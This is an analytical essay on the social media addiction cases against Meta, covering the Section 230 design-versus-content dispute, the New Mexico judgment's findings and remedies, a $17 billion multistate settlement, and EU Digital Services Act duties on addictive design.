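After the trial, Meta argued that K.G.M.'s addiction came from messages, likes and photos posted by other people, and that its features merely helped to publish them, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What* (2026) objects that lawyers have found a way to avoid Section 230 by suing over a platform's design instead of its content. Techdirt points out that the law also protects the smallest forum or blog with a comments section. If people can present any complaint about a post as a complaint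 about the software that displayed it, small sites could lose that protection too.

The objection is partly right, because infinite scroll can harm people only if they want to see what comes next. Kuhl's phrase "regardless of the content" is therefore more plausible if it means that the harm did not depend on any particular post.

Design can still be a cause of harm when the harm also depends on attractive content. Suppose a teenager sleeps eight hours when her feed stops after 50 posts and six when it never stops, with the same kinds of post in both. She loses two hours of sleep because the feed is endless. If both feeds showed only posts that bored her, she would sleep eight hours with either, so the harm requires both the endless design and the attractive content.

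This comparison is much harder to make for ranking. An engineer can add a stopping point without changing the selection of posts, but a new ranking changes which posts the teenager sees before she stops. A claim about ranking is therefore closer to a claim about content than a claim about notifications is, even though the company chose the weights in both. The companies could argue this on appeal. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, the law professor Eric Goldman lists other possible grounds for appeal, including that product liability law was developed for physical products and that K.G.M. had suffered earlier trauma.

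### What New Mexico proved

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public. In a briefing, the New Mexico Department of Justice described the case as one about Meta's conduct, "not content moderation".

In the first phase of the case, in March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. The jurors had to count young people who would not have used Meta's platforms had they known the risks. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the nuisance claim without a jury. His decision of 6 August, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), orders Meta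 to pay another $567 million into a fund and to add safeguards for minors.

Most of the evidence that Meta knew of the harm came from inside the company. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report that called autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications "addictive-like". A May 2020 presentation told staff that the part of the brain responsible for judgement and foresight is still developing in teenagers. Another page linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. In August 2022, staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use. The state's nuisance law requires a company to have acted knowingly, and these documents make it hard for Meta to claim it had no warning.

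Some of the evidence about design came from Arvind Narayanan, whose account of recommender systems helped to explain why companies rank by engagement. He testified as an expert that Meta could ask users more often what they value, give more weight to safety, and "measure value over the long run instead of very short-term experiments". He said such short-term experiments were common practice at Meta. Biedscheid quoted this testimony to show that maximising engagement was not the only way to build the algorithm.

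On causation, Biedscheid used an instruction that New Mexico courts give to juries. It says a cause must be "reasonably connected as a significant link" to the harm, but does not have to be the only explanation or the most recent one. The most specific evidence came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health science. Ward used a 2023 survey of students in the state and a review of medical research to estimate that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media.

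Estimates like this rely on an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would disappear if the exposure did. A standard formula is

AF = p(R − 1) / [1 + p(R − 1)]

where p is the share of people exposed and R is their risk divided by the risk of everyone else. In the same survey, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than students who used it less. If half of all students used it that often, the formula would attribute about 15% of cases to frequent use. But if half of the extra risk existed because depressed teenagers turn to their phones, the correct figure would be about 8%.

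Ward adjusted for other influences recorded in the survey, but a single survey cannot show whether the depression or the heavy use came first, and the estimate covers all social media, not just Meta's ranking. Meta's experts said studies do not definitively show that social media causes mental health problems. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to consider all the evidence together, including testimony from doctors and teachers. He added that even without Ward's percentages, more anxiety, depression and lost sleep were the "highly probable result" of how Meta pursued engagement.

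This is a lower standard than a scientist would use to isolate the effect of a ranking formula. Experiments on real feeds have mostly found little or no effect on general well-being, though they rarely studied minors and lasted months at most. A court also has to rule on the evidence available now, and can order a company to act when harm is probable. Biedscheid's conclusion is easier to defend where it concerns features that keep teenagers awake than where it holds that Meta's ranking helped cause a statewide mental health crisis.

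Meta also argued that other companies and social problems had contributed to the harm. Biedscheid agreed, but held that a substantial contributor is still liable, citing a California case against several makers of lead paint. He then reduced the state's proposed payment partly to reflect Meta's market share. Because he decided whether Meta was liable separately from how much it should pay, he could hold it responsible without first dividing the causes into exact shares.

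### Paying for the effect and leaving the source

During the trial, Meta compared itself to a polluting factory. Meta argued that a court could order a factory to stop its emissions and repair the damage, but not to close or make something else. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and ruled that Meta's platforms were the factory, posts and adverts were its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation were its pollution. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the ruling classified the way some of Meta's platforms operate as "a toxic emission".

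However, the order grants "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms", so it does not change how Meta chooses posts. Biedscheid denied this relief because he found that the state's requests were too vague to measure, would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business, and would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230 by directly altering how Meta displays content.

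He sorted other features by how closely they were connected to content:

| Feature | Connection to content | Order for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Push notifications | Weak | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, with exceptions for messages from connected users and urgent alerts |
| Like counts | Weak | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | Strong | No change |
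| Recommended posts | Strong | No change |

Biedscheid agreed that the features in the last two rows encourage problematic use. But they are common across the industry, and only Meta was before the court, so restricting them could have sent teenagers to its competitors without solving the problem. He left industry-wide rules to legislators and government agencies. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the judgment "historic" but criticised decades-old laws that limit what the state can do to protect children online, according to News From The States.

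The order keeps one limit on recommendations, which bars Meta from recommending a minor's account to an adult who has no connection with the child. Biedscheid considered such introductions the largest source of sexual exploitation on the platforms. In a 2019 internal test, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to groomers belonged to teenagers. Meta can comply by filtering out minors' accounts before it shows recommendations to these adults, so the ranking model can still reward the same engagement.

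Biedscheid's rulings on Section 230 are in some tension. He held that it did not protect Meta from liability because the state was suing over design, citing *Anderson*. He then held that it would probably prevent him from ordering a different algorithm. The rulings can be reconciled if making a company pay for a design's effects interferes less with publishing than telling it how to arrange posts. But a large enough payment also pressures a company to rearrange them, and an appeals court may not accept the distinction.

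The $567 million is also a fixed sum, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. Once Meta owes it, changing the ranking would not reduce it. Suppose a different ranking would cost Meta $50 million a year and prevent $80 million of harm a year. If Meta had to pay for each year's harm, it would save $30 million a year by making the change. The threat of further lawsuits could have a similar effect, but only if Meta expects courts to detect the harm and trace it to ranking.

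The other safeguards are limits on how much of the feed young people see and information about its risks. A limit of 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram is about three hours a day. The heaviest 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on it, so the limit would cut their use by more than a third. The feed could still promote whatever holds their attention during the hours allowed.

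Meta must also show minors a weekly banner with links to safety information, and show new users under 18 a daily screen for their first month. Biedscheid described these disclosures as a way to reduce harms that he could not address more directly. However, the *Digital Addiction* experiment suggests that information may do little to change habits.

The order runs for five years and applies only in New Mexico. Biedscheid refused to appoint an outside monitor because the state had not defined what the monitor would measure, so Meta must report on its own compliance every six months. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* adds that Meta has no deadline for introducing the safeguards and has said it will appeal.

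Design claims can also affect features unrelated to engagement. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* expresses more concern about the role of encrypted messaging in the New Mexico case than about claims over scrolling or notifications. The final order lets Facebook and WhatsApp keep end-to-end encryption but bars Instagram, which had already dropped it, from restoring it during the five years.

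A later $25 billion penalty against Meta in New Mexico comes from a separate case about user data. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) report in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that Meta has a strong basis for seeking a reduction.

### The multistate settlement

A larger trial began in federal court in Oakland, California, in August 2026 and ended after about a week without a verdict. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states that sued Meta in 2023 to go to trial. On 26 August, state attorneys general announced that Meta would pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). That is about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion. The New Mexico jury penalty and fund together equal less than two days of that revenue.

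The states accused Meta of deliberately designing features to addict children and of hiding the danger. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that their lawyer made a similar argument in opening statements, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta had focused on how often and how long people used its products even when this harmed their well-being. Because the case settled, the jury never decided what Meta knew, whether its design caused harm or which features were at fault. The payment suggests that Meta preferred settling to the risk of continuing, but it does not prove the states' claims.

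That risk was hard to estimate. Meta said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts considered unlikely or impossible. Meta also called the states' calculations "unmoored", according to Law360's *Meta Pans States' Bid For $1.4T In Social Media Addiction MDL*.

Under the proposed settlement, Meta would set a hard limit on children's daily use, add pauses, stop push notifications during school hours, and limit like counts. It would also strengthen age checks, parental controls, and controls on harmful content. These measures resemble those in the New Mexico order but would reach far more children. Ortutay mentions no change to the objective that Meta's ranking system optimizes.

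In the same federal litigation, the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already separated design from speech in a different way. In a brief to an appeals court, Meta (2025) said she had correctly treated claims about certain features as claims about publishing, but objected that she had still allowed claims that it failed to warn users about those features. Under her ruling, a company could be free to keep a feature but liable for not warning users of its risks.

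Gonzalez Rogers had also dismissed claims against Zuckerberg personally in November 2024, holding that control over a company is not enough to make an executive liable for what it does. That legal question is narrower than whether he was morally to blame for a particular decision. The Los Angeles and New Mexico judgments likewise placed liability on companies.

### The European duty to look for risks

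The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to look for and reduce certain harms, whether or not an injured user sues. They must assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks explicitly include harm to minors and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. Platforms must also consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to these risks, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them.

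This changes what a regulator has to prove. K.G.M. had to show that a platform's design was a substantial factor in her own harm. The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, can act if a company assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, without tracing a particular illness to the feed. Companies also have a duty to investigate risks, so ignorance is a weak defence. The law still protects platforms from liability for illegal posts they do not know about, but they must manage the risks of their own systems.

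The company must pay for an independent audit each year and offer at least one version of its feed that does not use profiling. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue. Like the American judgments, these penalties apply to companies, not to the managers who approved a design.

The Commission's first action over addictive design concerned a TikTok Lite rewards programme that gave people points for activities such as watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings in April 2024, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU. The Commission secured this without a trial over whether the programme had made anyone ill.

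In February 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding that the addictive design of TikTok's main app broke the law. The finding covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. According to the Commission, TikTok had not properly assessed the risks and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night. The Commission said TikTok might have to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommendations. TikTok rejected the findings. A preliminary finding carries no fine, and the company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision. In May 2024 the Commission had also opened an investigation into whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children.

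The European approach can therefore regulate the ranking system that Biedscheid left alone, and it can apply the same duties to TikTok, YouTube and Meta. It still has the measurement problem that troubled him. "Reasonable, proportionate and effective" is no more precise than many of the requests he rejected as vague, and the company writes the first assessment itself. If the company relies on two-week tests, it could report honestly and still miss a habit that takes a year to form, and an auditor who reviewed only those tests would miss it too.
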